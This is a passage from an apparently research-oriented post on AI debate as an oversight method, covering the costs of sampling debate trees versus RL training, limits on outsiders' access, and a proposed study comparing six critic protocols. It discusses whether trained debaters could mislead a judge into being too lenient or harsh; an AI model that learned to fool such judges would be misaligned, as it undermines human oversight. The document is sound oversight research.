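Much of the difference in cost comes from the models. At the same prices, and assuming 2,000 tokens of input and 768 of output per call, a full tree for the Qwen model would cost about $25, so ten problems would cost as much as one training run. Sampling still has an advantage, because one tree covers every combination of pressure on the proposer and the critic, while each RL run covers only one.

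Rebuttals account for 50,000 of the tree's 52,500 calls. Without them, a tree for Sonnet would cost about $24 at the same average price per call. At about a cent per call, the simpler parts of the audit (one solution, one critique and one verdict for each of 200 problems) would cost around $6, though models that reason at length would cost more.

### What outsiders can train

Wells and colleagues trained their debaters on Tinker, a hosted service on which customers write the training procedure and the provider runs the hardware. Such services let a small team choose the debate rules and the source of reward, and then examine the trained debaters, without owning large machines. But training four set-ups with three repeats each costs $3,000, and a larger or newer model can easily cost ten times as much. The team has since left Tinker to make its training faster and cheaper.

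Suitable problems may be harder to find than computing power. Wells and colleagues want tasks whose answers are easy to score and where large open models still have room to improve, but developers have already trained heavily on many of the obvious ones.

Tinker offers open models but not closed frontier models. The most capable debater in a published training experiment seems to be a DeepMind model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge in that experiment is publicly available, but the problems and the RL algorithm are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly. Published training runs also leave open whether debate works on tasks without checkable answers, such as planning research, where developers would need it most.

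Wells and colleagues have also come to think that AI companies may want their most capable model as the judge, if it is no less trustworthy than its predecessors. Most experiments deliberately use a weak judge, so they provide little evidence about that arrangement. Outsiders can audit a frontier model as a judge but can't train a frontier debater against it.

### A study to validate the method

Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its tree with full training runs. The comparison would be most convincing if the researchers published their predictions before training. They could use an open model of about 30 billion parameters, a fixed judge with public weights, and problems that the model only sometimes solves.

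Six protocols would cover the main disputes: no critic, a fixed critic that must attack, a trained critic that must attack, a trained critic that may concede, a trained critic limited to 100 words, and a trained critic followed by a rebuttal. For each, the researchers would sample debates on 30 problems and record their predictions of the accuracy, whether it will fall as the judge's approval rises, and whether the judge will become too harsh or too lenient. They would also rank the protocols by a simple starting statistic, the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions to the same problem.

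They would then train three times on each protocol. At the prices above, the 18 runs would cost $4,500 and the sampling less than $1,000. Harder problems would probably need longer reasoning and a larger budget. With only six protocols, the predicted and actual rankings would need a correlation of about 0.83 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, so testing specific predictions may be more informative than comparing rankings. For example, Arcadia's and DeepMind's results lead to opposite predictions about whether a fixed critic will do as well as a trained one.

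The researchers should measure accuracy both on the 30 sampled problems and on new ones. If the predictions hold only for the sampled problems, sampling has probably missed something that the model learned across questions. With public weights, the researchers could also calculate how likely the original model was to write what the trained critic writes. A new tactic with a probability of one in a million would not have appeared in any sample of practical size. If the probability was one in twenty, the tactic was in the samples, and the problem is how the researchers scored or selected them.

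The simple statistic might also rank the protocols as accurately as the tree does. In that case, researchers could compare protocols for a few dollars and spend the rest of their budget on training.
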